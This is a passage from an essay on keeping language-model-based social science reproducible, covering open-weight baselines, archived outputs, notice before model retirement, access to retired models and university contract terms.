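An open-weight baseline is probably the best value. A researcher who has labelled her texts with a closed model can relabel 2,000 of them with an open one for a dollar or less, at the prices in the social science test. If the finding holds, later researchers can repeat the work on the open model. If it doesn't, readers learn that the finding depends on the model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) goes further and advises researchers, in its subtitle, to start small, start open and validate. Agreement between two models is still only moderate evidence because, as Karjus warns, models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

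Archived outputs let others check a study's results and need little storage, though they can't replace the model. Short labels for 170,623 events would take up roughly 20 megabytes. Medical teams often can't publish their texts but can keep them for approved colleagues to inspect.

Longer notice before a model is retired would mainly help researchers whose papers are under review. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is less than a third of the time a journal typically takes to decide. A year's notice would cover the review and leave time for any extra test a reviewer requests, but it would cost a provider more than publishing earliest retirement dates, which Anthropic already does.

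Access to retired models would do more, and it needn't be continuous. A provider could load an old model for one week every three months and run all the requests researchers had submitted in the meantime. Anthropic came close to this in early 2026, when it said that after retiring Claude Opus 3 it would keep the model available to paying users of its app, and through the API on request. But Anthropic chose the model and decides who gets API access. An independent panel could give priority to studies that measured something with the model or tested the model itself. Karjus argues that exact repetition matters less when a model only helped with exploration or code, and points out that nobody expects to rehire the same research assistants to repeat a study.

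Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, but providers have good reason not to give such weights to every university, since thieves or rivals might obtain them. A national laboratory could keep copies and run approved experiments without releasing the weights. Governments would have to pay for this, and companies would have to agree to it.

Universities have the most bargaining power just before they sign a contract. California State, for example, could ask OpenAI for a limit on price rises at renewal, notice before usage limits change, and a way to export prompts, files and custom assistants in a format that other products can read. It could also ask for a deadline for appeals when OpenAI suspends a researcher, and written permission for benchmarking. A small college is unlikely to get such terms alone, but groups of universities already buy software and journal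 subscriptions together and could negotiate AI contracts the same way.
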